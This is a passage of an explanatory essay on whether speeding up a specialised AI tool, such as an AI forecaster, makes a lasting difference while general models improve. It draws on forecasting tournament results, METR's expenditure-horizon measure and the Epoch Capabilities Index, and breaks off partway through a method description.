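# How much it matters to speed up a particular AI tool while AI in general advances

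## What does it mean to speed up one AI tool while all of AI improves?

Some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) might help people cope with the dangers of advanced AI. Forecasting systems could warn governments of trouble earlier, negotiation systems could help rivals find terms they both accept, and automated researchers could look for ways to keep later systems under control. Some researchers therefore want to develop such tools sooner. But the general models underneath these tools improve very fast whether or not anyone works on a particular tool, and a team may spend a year building something that the next ordinary chatbot can do on its own. How much the team's work mattered then depends on how much sooner people had the tool and what they did with the extra time.

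Forecasting is a current example. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), reported in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems from startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Alexander estimated that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them and expected the general models to match the top humans by the end of the year. Until recently, clients who wanted forecasts this good on their own questions had to hire superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks.

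Suppose a team has such a tool working six months before general models can do the same job. For those six months, some people can get on demand an answer that used to take weeks. After that, anyone with a chatbot can get forecasts about as good, so the team hasn't changed what AI can eventually do. The head start has a lasting effect only if someone uses the tool for a question that matters. For example, if a health ministry orders vaccines based on a forecast, the effect may last long after general models catch up.

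The six-month gap is between the startups as a group and general models. If Mantic had never existed, FutureSearch and Preseen would still have been at work, so Mantic's own contribution is the gap between it and the next specialist, which may be much less than six months.

### From a general model to a tool

A general model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train on huge amounts of data until it can handle many different tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of such a model into development and deployment. In development, engineers design the network, train it and enhance it with further training. In deployment, people use it as a general system, such as a chatbot, or as a component of another product.

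A forecasting tool is usually a product of this kind, and much of what makes it a forecaster is outside the network. According to Alexander's earlier piece *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), engineers usually take a leading general model and write a scaffold around it. The scaffold is a program that guides the model through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand part of the work to subordinate copies. Using the result feels much like using any other AI, but it is slower and more expensive because it does more work per question. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a scaffolded model can fetch dated evidence, pass sums to a calculator or a specialist statistical model, and revise its forecast as news arrives. Builders do not always know which parts improve the forecasts. The survey cites one experiment in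 which researchers removed the language model from several such forecasters, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

Still, early results suggest that scaffolding can add a lot. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did not do significantly better in a live tournament than answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have done. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news before answering and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. The two were tested on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

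The other route is fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on examples of the task itself. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) mentions a 2025 project by Turtel and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. This narrowed the gap to human superforecasters without closing it. Lu's work that year also narrowed the gap without closing it, but did so by moving to the most advanced general models. The two projects illustrate the problem, since work on forecasting in particular and general progress in AI both led to better forecasts.

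One new general model can improve many tools at once. Programs that forecast elections, draft treaty language or find flaws in software all depend on a general model's ability to read, reason and write code. When a better model appears, each company can put it inside its existing scaffold, and all three products may improve within days. The bare model also improves, which raises the standard a specialised tool has to beat. Background growth is this improvement that happens without any work on the particular tool.

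AI in general is improving rapidly in late 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equality, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. Better scaffolds and better models both contributed to the rise, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

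Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a useful witness because a year earlier he had judged that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and points to how dramatically the models improve as computation increases. (He also works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the matter.)

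The pace of general progress also varies. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, James Tillman argues that general capabilities have probably advanced faster since developers taught models to spend more computation on each problem while answering it. Tillman adds that laboratories have begun only within the past year to master models that keep improving when they spend far more computation on a problem than they did in training. If this continues, a tool's builders will be competing with general progress that is accelerating.

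### Speedup, lead and persistence

A *speedup* is how many months earlier a tool comes into useful service because of the extra work. A *lead* is how far the specialised tool outperforms general models on the same task at the same date. *Persistence* is how long the lead lasts before background growth or another developer closes it.

A tool's lead over general chatbots can differ from the speedup its makers achieved. A tool may be far ahead of every chatbot even though its makers didn't speed anything up, because a rival would have launched the same thing in the same week. A lead may also last after general models reach the tool's original standard, if the makers can put each new model into their scaffold and keep the tool better than the model alone.

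The definition of speedup refers to useful service because a tool that works in a laboratory has so far helped nobody. Let T be the date at which a system can do the job and *a* the delay before a given user relies on it. The speedup for that user, measured against a general model, is

(T of the general model − T of the tool) + (*a* of the general model − *a* of the tool).

The first bracket is how much earlier the tool is invented. The second corrects this to how much earlier it is in use, and the correction can be larger than the first bracket itself. Suppose a specialised forecaster works in January and general models catch up in July, so the first bracket is six months. If a ministry needs three months to adopt either system, the second bracket is zero and the ministry gains the full six months.

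Now suppose the ministry needs nine months to vet an unfamiliar startup, but only one month to approve a new feature in a chatbot it already licenses. The startup's tool would enter service in October and the chatbot's feature in August. The sum is minus two months, and since the ministry can use the chatbot instead, it gains nothing from the tool's early invention.

By the same arithmetic, people can speed up the use of AI without inventing anything. Suppose a second ministry has no AI contract and would take nine months from July to finish its legal checks and staff training. If a team does that work in the first half of the year, the ministry can start using the general model the day it becomes good enough in July. The ministry then gets the tool nine months sooner, although the model was invented no earlier.

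### Differential technological development

The idea that the order of inventions matters, even if the inventions themselves are hard to stop, predates the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the premise that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But they can influence how fast technologies are developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for instance, he thought societies should deploy defences before many independent powers can get the weapons. His proposal covers implementation and deployment as well as invention, so it would include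 putting a vaccine into use as well as designing it.

The same essay listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom granted that it had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other risks. Many people in the present debate instead see general AI as a danger and look to narrower tools for protection.

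By 2014 Bostrom had sharpened the premise into the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the conjecture seriously but argues that the order in which technologies arrive remains open. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and the New World would then have escaped massive pandemics. The example shows why order matters, but it is a doubtful guide to AI tools. Sandberg's argument relies on many technologies developing slowly and independently, which leaves their order largely to chance, whereas AI tools develop quickly and depend on the same models as the dangers they are supposed to address.

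Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to innovation policy in *Differential technology development*. They drew on climate policy, where governments promote low-emission energy ahead of more polluting sources. They recommend that funders and regulators look across a portfolio of technologies, consider delaying those that raise a risk, and advance those that defend against it, make the risky technology safer or replace it. This works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues make the modest and probably justified claim that both are "sometimes viable".

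Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider audience and gave it a political side. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called for "d/acc", an acceleration in which the *d* may stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power, such as air filtering, rapid vaccines and secure software. In *d/acc* (2025), he wrote that the criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety who expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that, with so little time, accelerating good technologies would not be enough and governments would also have to slow the bad ones. In response, Buterin discussed legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a capacity to cut the world's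 available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

### The case for acceleration, and the case that it is wasted

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies the older strategy to AI. It focuses on speeding up helpful tools because one group can do that on its own, whereas delaying harmful ones may need wide agreement. It sorts the promising tools into three categories.

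- Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and think clearly about it. AI forecasting is an example. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) imagines a version that anyone could query like a search engine.
- Coordination tools help groups with different interests act together. An automated negotiator could search for a bargain on the basis of confidential information that the parties would not show one another.
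- Risk-targeted tools address one specific danger, as when AI systems automate research into the safety of AI.

Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key AI application forward by decades, because markets will supply valuable tools soon after they become possible. Some tools might be sped up by "only a few months or weeks", especially where the profits are obvious or the field is in fashion. Tools that are less rewarding to build, harder to envision or held up by other obstacles could be sped up by many months or even years. Even a small speedup could be crucial, because AI may change a great deal in a few months, and a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it addresses rather than after. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore conclude that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already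 be focusing on such tools.

The opposing view is that the effort is wasted because general progress will deliver these tools anyway. Anyone who wants a better forecaster can just wait for next year's general model, on which a large company will have spent far more than a small team could. If the tool is useful, firms will package it for profit. The team that hurried will have delivered it only a few months early, using skilled people who could have worked on something that general progress will not bring. On this view, Alexander's six months are the proof, since general models are catching up with the specialists even though nobody built them for forecasting.

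Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) grant that strong and lasting boosts will generally be hard to achieve, and that markets or better models may swamp the investment. The case for acceleration then rests on the possibility that the boost could come at a crucial moment or last for a reasonable time, perhaps because early progress leads to further progress.

Forecasting is also a hard case for the accelerators, and in a way an unrepresentative one, because it can be profitable. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and money like that attracts competitors without help from philanthropists. A system for verifying a treaty has no such market. A better general model would help with the reading and reasoning, but someone would still have to win the trust of both governments and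 arrange access to the sites. A team that started that work early might gain much more than six months.

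## Does the next general model erase a specialised tool's lead?

The next general model often erases a specialised tool's lead, but not always. In 2023, general models overtook expensive specialised ones in finance and medicine within months. AI forecasters that keep using an old model have fallen behind just as fast. But in 2026, the best forecasters whose makers upgraded them with each new model were still ahead of general models used on their own, and in protein structure prediction a specialised network kept its lead over general models for years.

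### How a lead disappears

Companies may have taken the best opportunities before a philanthropic team arrives. In prediction markets, for example, the founder whose AI made $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money. A grant for one more trading bot would achieve little. Forethought's appendices discuss this problem and three other ways extra work can achieve nothing. Its answer is that funders can choose applications the market rewards poorly. This is sensible, but a tool that no company would pay to build may also have nobody to maintain it when the grant runs out.

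A grant can also displace money that would have come anyway. Suppose investors are ready to put $5 million into a negotiation tool, and a foundation gives its makers $2 million first. If the makers then raise only $3 million from the investors, the tool still has a $5 million budget and probably arrives on the same date. Forethought replies that markets may need a year or two to adjust, so the grant can have an effect until then. A working demonstration may also persuade investors to put in more than they had planned. Rivals funded by that money will shorten the first team's lead, but users will get a better tool sooner.

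Later automation can make the work easy to repeat. If a team spends 2026 writing software that an AI agent could write in an afternoon in 2027, its lead ends as soon as somebody asks an agent for the same thing. Forethought therefore favours work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs people to take part, or biological experiments limited by how fast organisms grow.

Finally, a change of technique can make the work irrelevant. Deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) did this to earlier machine translation programs. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, when techniques will have changed less. It also favours resources that many kinds of model can use, such as good datasets, over scaffolding written for one model. These suggestions can conflict, because scaffolding is often the quickest way to improve a tool this year but also the most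 likely to be made redundant by the next model.

Lukas Finnveden made a related argument earlier, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thought it was easy to improve forecasting and other epistemic tools in the short run, but expected much of that work to stop mattering after a couple of years. One reason is what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods using more computation tend to beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by hand. For example, an engineer might write a rule telling a forecaster to check how often similar events happened in the past, but a model that has practised on a million resolved questions may learn when that rule helps and when it misleads, and can improve further as computation gets cheaper.

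Finnveden's other reason is that richer developers will do some of the work better. Large AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents that can work for a long time and navigate ordinary websites, so a small forecasting team that builds its own browsing agent is competing with all of them.

He therefore recommended work that becomes more useful as computing power grows, such as having AI systems write forecasting questions and later check the answers, which produces large amounts of training data. He also thought a short-lived lead could have lasting benefits. The people on the project learn skills they can apply to the next model, and a good demonstration may persuade governments or AI companies to invest, even if its methods soon go out of date.

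### Finance and medicine in 2023

Two well-known cases from 2023 fit Finnveden's argument. In March, Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial documents. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, two weeks earlier. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two on several financial tasks. On questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents, but on most of the tasks it had been behind GPT-4 since it appeared.

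In medicine, the lead alternated between specialised and general models. At the end of 2022, Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, scored about 67% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not adapted to medicine, scored about 81% in March 2023. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May. In November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without retraining it. Their method, Medprompt, shows the model solved questions similar to the new one, has it reason step by step, and picks its most common answer over several attempts with the options reordered each time.

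Google's first lead lasted about three months and its second about six. Medprompt is itself a kind of scaffolding, so the last result doesn't mean that all work on a particular task is wasted. It does suggest that specialised training was a poor investment compared with a method that anyone could move to the next model in a few days. (These were exam questions, and a hospital choosing between the systems would need other evidence.)

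### AI forecasters over several generations of models

Forecasting allows a longer comparison, because Metaculus has entered simple bots in its own tournaments since 2024. These bots typically search the news, give a general model a prompt of about 30 lines, ask for five forecasts and submit a combination of them. Outside competitors enter more elaborate systems. All the bots answer before the events happen, so the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data. Scores are relative to the field, with zero as the average, and a bot gains points by giving more probability than its rivals to what happened.

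The plain bots fell in the rankings as models improved, whereas they should have risen if general progress erased specialised leads. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the best plain bot finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in four successive tournaments. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it came 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. The field also grew, from 96 bots to 134 and then 173. The fall from 14th to 18th therefore means little, because both places are about a tenth of the way down the table. But the fall from 2nd place is too large for the number of entrants to explain.

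The choice of model explains part of it. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the tournament of early 2025 for Metaculus, noted that most competitors didn't use OpenAI's o1 because of its cost. The plain bot that won ran o1, so it may have won because it had a better model than most of its rivals. By autumn, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey used a leading model, and the plain bots had lost that advantage. In spring 2026 the comparison may even have favoured the specialists, because they could update their bots during the season and Metaculus didn't update its own. Metaculus's best bot ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed competitors who answered the survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

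The autumn 2025 tournament allows a cleaner comparison, because the five best elaborate bots and a plain bot all ran GPT-5. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the elaborate bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the plain bot, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in general models. This probably overstates what a good scaffold adds, because choosing the five best bots after the tournament selects partly for luck.

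A bot that nobody updates falls behind quickly. Wilson and Bash followed one that kept running GPT-4o. It came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next tournament and 44th, second to last, in the one after that. The bot had hardly changed, but its competitors had moved to better models. A maintained scaffold has done much better, and Metaculus thinks models have become clearly better at using forecasting scaffolds since autumn 2025. That is plausible, since a model that plans its research well gains more from being allowed twenty searches than one that would keep repeating the same search.

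Specialised and general systems are closer on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the best AI in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was a general model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports later standings in which two outside entries, a specialised system from the startup Cassi AI and a preview of xAI's general model Grok 4.20, were tied ahead of the institute's own runs of GPT-5 and other general models.

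In July 2026 a specialist, Cassi, still led the AI systems, with two large AI companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, close behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that entries from all three were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for each, filters out old or irrelevant material and combines the forecasts of several models. Its makers had made only incremental improvements to this design since January. The two large companies may also have used scaffolds, which the rules allow, so their results don't show that plain models had caught up.

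Other entries caught up with the leader faster on the questions that ForecastBench generates automatically from data series such as economic statistics. Until shortly before the July report, a DeepMind entry was the only one ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary rankings. By July, 17 entries were above them, and the top three came from another specialist, Torchcast.

*Not So Fast*, a critique of ForecastBench from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. This weakens the comparison with humans but doesn't affect the gap between specialised and general AI, because ForecastBench scores both in the same way. Dominus's objection in *The Copier Line* (2026) matters more here. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus found that by August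 2026 none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A specialised system could therefore outrank a general model just by staying closer to the price, without knowing more about the world.

Contests against humans avoid part of this problem, and the specialised bots' advantage looks larger in them. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, while the plain Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130. De Neufville showed that specialised bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer Cup in late August. The gap may have narrowed since. Alexander put it at six months in November, down from the nine that Metaculus had calculated for the previous autumn. But the two estimates used different methods, and in July several people in the field had told him that nine months was too low.

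### Which scaffolding lasts?

Many additions to a model do little or soon become redundant. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, an essay by a competitor in these tournaments, argues that AI companies eventually build many of the easy improvements into the models themselves. Longer reasoning is one example. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight general models at a standard setting and at one that makes them reason for longer. All eight scored higher with longer reasoning, and GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Any customer can choose that setting, so a team that had written software to make an older model think for longer would have lost most of its advantage.

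Tuned prompts have done poorly too. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the human crowd's, and by that measure it beat the ordinary prompt. But it did worse in the live tournament of autumn 2025, scoring 2.8 points per question over about 350 questions, against 4.7 for the ordinary prompt. Metaculus has also found that prompt wording matters less with stronger models.

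Improvements to a bot's research have held up better than instructions on how to think. In autumn 2025, the best plain bot came 14th, while a version modified to decide what to search for next came 10th. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a survey of 48 bots from spring 2026, recommends that makers put more effort into research features, such as reading web pages, than into reasoning features. The correlations behind this advice were mostly weak, but it is plausible that software for finding evidence would stay useful longer, because a better model still needs to look up recent news.

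Finnveden imagined that future forecasting systems would work without a series of hard-coded steps. He gave no date, and it hasn't happened yet. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, runs several fixed research processes before it forecasts, and Cassi's system also works in stages.

Extra training has produced a more limited advantage. After Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), on forecasting questions, it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Metaculus reviewed several such efforts and found none that matched the best general models of its time. A specially trained model can still be useful because it may cost less to run. It may also make different mistakes from other models, which makes it worth including when averaging several models' forecasts.

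Even a scaffold that beats every plain model may be easy to copy. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. In the previous autumn's survey, the hours makers spent on their bots barely correlated with the scores (0.08), and some top-ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. The spring leaders were also too close together for Metaculus to say which was best. Most attempts to specialise gain nothing. In spring 2026, 94 of the 111 outside bots finished behind the best plain one, although some did so partly because they skipped questions.

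### What does it cost to repeat the work?

If AI can repeat a team's work cheaply, the team's lead won't last. In July 2026 the research organisation METR proposed a way to measure how close AI is to this. METR takes a problem with a numerical score that people have already worked on, and estimates how much improvement they achieve per dollar of labour. It then runs an AI agent on the same problem and records how much the score improves as the agent spends more. Agents tend to make some quick gains and then slow down, so they are better value than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and the people would achieve the same improvement.

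METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips of a given type. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contestants told METR about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and brought a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI estimate the effort behind the other improvements and, after correcting for its tendency to guess too low, got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

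METR then let six AI models spend up to about $10,000 each, including the cost of the chips for their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up on retesting. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, the amount for which it and people would each gain about 1.3% (3,300 / 2,500). It gained little more after that and finished at about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4%.

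These figures depend heavily on the estimated price of human work. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be only $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, but $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the model's gain, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact finishing line. METR tested agents working alone, so people working with agents may be able to repeat a good deal more.

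METR estimates that the contestants' work since 2024 was worth about $250,000. So an agent of mid-2026 could replace a few thousand dollars' worth of further work on the problem, but nowhere near all of it. The amount an agent could replace is probably rising fast. By April, METR (2026) had counted four recent records credited to AI agents. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the measured gap, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These percentages can't be converted into dollars, but they suggest that METR's horizons were out of date within months.

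Copying a known improvement takes less effort than finding a new one, whoever does it. Early in the contest, people mostly borrowed techniques from elsewhere, and each 1% of improvement cost only about $200 of labour. METR estimates that original improvements took about eight times as much effort per 1% as borrowed ones. A team that publishes its methods therefore shortens its own lead, though it may be glad to if it wants many people to have the tool.

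At METR's wage, a forecasting bot that took 40 hours to build represents $6,000 of labour, and one that took four months of full-time work represents about $100,000. An agent's time horizon on one problem may be a bad guide to its horizon on another, so these figures may not show whether an agent could soon replace only the cheaper bot. A NanoGPT contestant can test a change in a couple of minutes, though confirming a small gain takes many runs. Someone who changes a forecaster has to wait for events or test it on past questions whose answers the model may already know. This makes forecasting harder to improve automatically, for both the specialist and any rivals.

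### Where a specialised lead has lasted

Protein structure prediction is the best-known example. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 network predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and GPT-4, but neither made such a network unnecessary. In 2024 DeepMind replaced AlphaFold 2 with another specialised network, AlphaFold 3.

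AlphaFold 2 differs from AI forecasters mainly in what it learned from. It was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it used records of how related proteins vary between species. Its designers shaped the network around this data. A chatbot forecasts better as it improves at reading and reasoning about text, because that is most of what a forecaster does. The same improvement helps much less with predicting the positions of thousands of atoms.

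The protein structures were public, however, so other specialists could use them too. By July 2021, about seven months after DeepMind announced its results, researchers led by the University of Washington had come close to the same accuracy with a network called RoseTTAFold. DeepMind's lead over general models lasted much longer, for years.

In a smaller and more recent example, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave general models one hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest programs written by people. Those programs had been refined for years, so the result may reflect the time limit more than the model's ability. Still, it suggests that accumulated work can protect a lead until someone gives an AI the time and money to repeat that work.

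Language models also haven't displaced every older forecasting method. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* finds them most promising where a forecast depends on written evidence or needs an explanation, but finds no good grounds for treating them as general replacements for statistical models of numerical series. A tool that predicts electricity demand from years of hourly readings may lose little of its lead when the next general language model is released.

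A lead is therefore more likely to last if the tool depends on something general developers can't easily get, such as a set of measurements, confidential records or, in treaty verification, access to the sites. It also helps if improvements are slow or expensive to test, because an agent then can't try hundreds of versions overnight, and if there is too little profit to attract rivals. Both of these conditions also hinder the tool's own makers.

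The makers also need to be able to put a new model into the tool quickly. They can then run the model alone on the same tasks to see which of their additions still help. An ordinary forecasting scaffold has little else to protect its lead, because its evidence is mostly on the public web, its methods are easy to copy and its market is crowded. Even so, regularly replacing the underlying model seems to have kept the best of these scaffolds ahead of plain general models for at least a year.

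## How can a tool's lead be measured in months?

Metaculus equated the best forecasting bots' advantage of 5 to 11 points per question with nine months of general progress. A funder choosing between a better forecaster and a better negotiation tool could not compare them by points, because they share no score, but could compare their leads in months. Converting a gain into months requires knowing how fast general models improve at the same task. One can wait until they reach the tool's score, use an index of general capability, or estimate how much extra training computation would have brought the same improvement. These methods can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more for the same tool.

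### Waiting for general models to catch up

The simplest method is to record the tool's score at launch and note when a general model first reaches that score on its own. If a tool scores 70% in January and the first general model to score 70% appears in September, the lead was eight months. This method needs no assumption about the speed of progress, but it can measure the lead only once the lead is over, which is too late for someone deciding in January whether to fund the tool.

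A team can measure its scaffold's lead without waiting for new models by running the scaffold on last year's model and finding the later model that does equally well without it. If that model came out nine months after the old one, the scaffold's lead was nine months at the time. The lead may be shorter on the next model.

Scores are noisy, so one also has to decide what counts as catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how far open-weight models were behind the leading closed ones. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the gap grew to six months. A startup and a sceptic using the same data could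 disagree just as much about the startup's lead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a clock

Epoch measured that gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. A single benchmark can't measure the gap for long because, according to Epoch, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once a benchmark is saturated, the best models' scores are too close to full marks to tell the models apart.

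*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method behind the index. Examiners use a similar one to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the available results, and C is the model's ECI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. For a sense of size, Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions that when the index was new, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI can complete.

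In the May comparison, the four-month gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). At that rate of 2 points a month, a tool that adds 5 points would have a lead of about 2.5 months. Under the stricter rule for catching up, 8 points correspond to six months, so the tool's lead would be 3.75 months. In October 2025, Epoch had equated 7 points with three months, which would make the lead 2.1 months.

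The estimate of 2.5 months is probably too low. Epoch's example of an 8-point gap is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch arises because the four-month rule treats an open-weight model as level with any older leader that isn't significantly better, while the 8 points are the full difference between the best scores on a given day. Dividing the 8 points by four months therefore makes progress look faster than it was.

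The rate at which the top score rises gives a better conversion from points to months. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain equals about 4.3 months of progress.

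This trend has held up reasonably well. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June, and it predicted 165.3 points for early September. GPT-6 Astra, released then, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But the 90% interval for a new leading model at that date ran from 162 to 171, and at the usual pace scores take more than seven months to rise by nine points.

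Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and none of the models in Epoch's data from the next two months beat it, although the trend line passed 163 in early July. A model's past score can also change, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in September, equal to two months of progress, although the model hadn't changed. A calculated lead of one or two months could easily be measurement error.

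### Why a general index may mislead for one task

Most tools have no ECI score because Epoch needs at least four benchmark results for each model. A specialised model can also get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. An alternative is to use the curve for a single benchmark that resembles the tool's task, but the result depends heavily on how steep that curve is.

The same gain in score can equal different amounts of progress on different benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a programming test, has a slope of 0.08. If a scaffold raised a model's score from 48% to 72% on both, a general model would need about 5 more index points to match that gain on ARC-AGI, or roughly four months of progress. On WeirdML it would need about 13 points, or eleven months.

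General models may also improve at different speeds on different tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found that three had sped up when reasoning models arrived. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. The fourth, based on WeirdML, had not sped up, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it. A computer can't easily check whether a negotiator got the best available deal, so progress in negotiation may not have sped up either. If negotiation scores still rose at the old rate of 6 points a year, a 5-point lead would last ten months instead of 4.3.

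Individual models also score unevenly across fields. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 combines 170 in mathematics with 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress on the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using the software score to convert a software tool's lead into months. The method scales each field to advance at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether software has advanced faster than mathematics over the years.

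Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which supports using a single index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation between models' rankings of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This is partly because models released years apart perform differently on almost every task. The index is therefore more reliable for measuring a gap of two years than one of four months, and most tools' leads are closer to four months.

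### Compute-equivalent gain

A third approach measures the gain by the amount of computation needed to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the score of a model that developers trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a scaffold or access to a calculator, and measure the score again.
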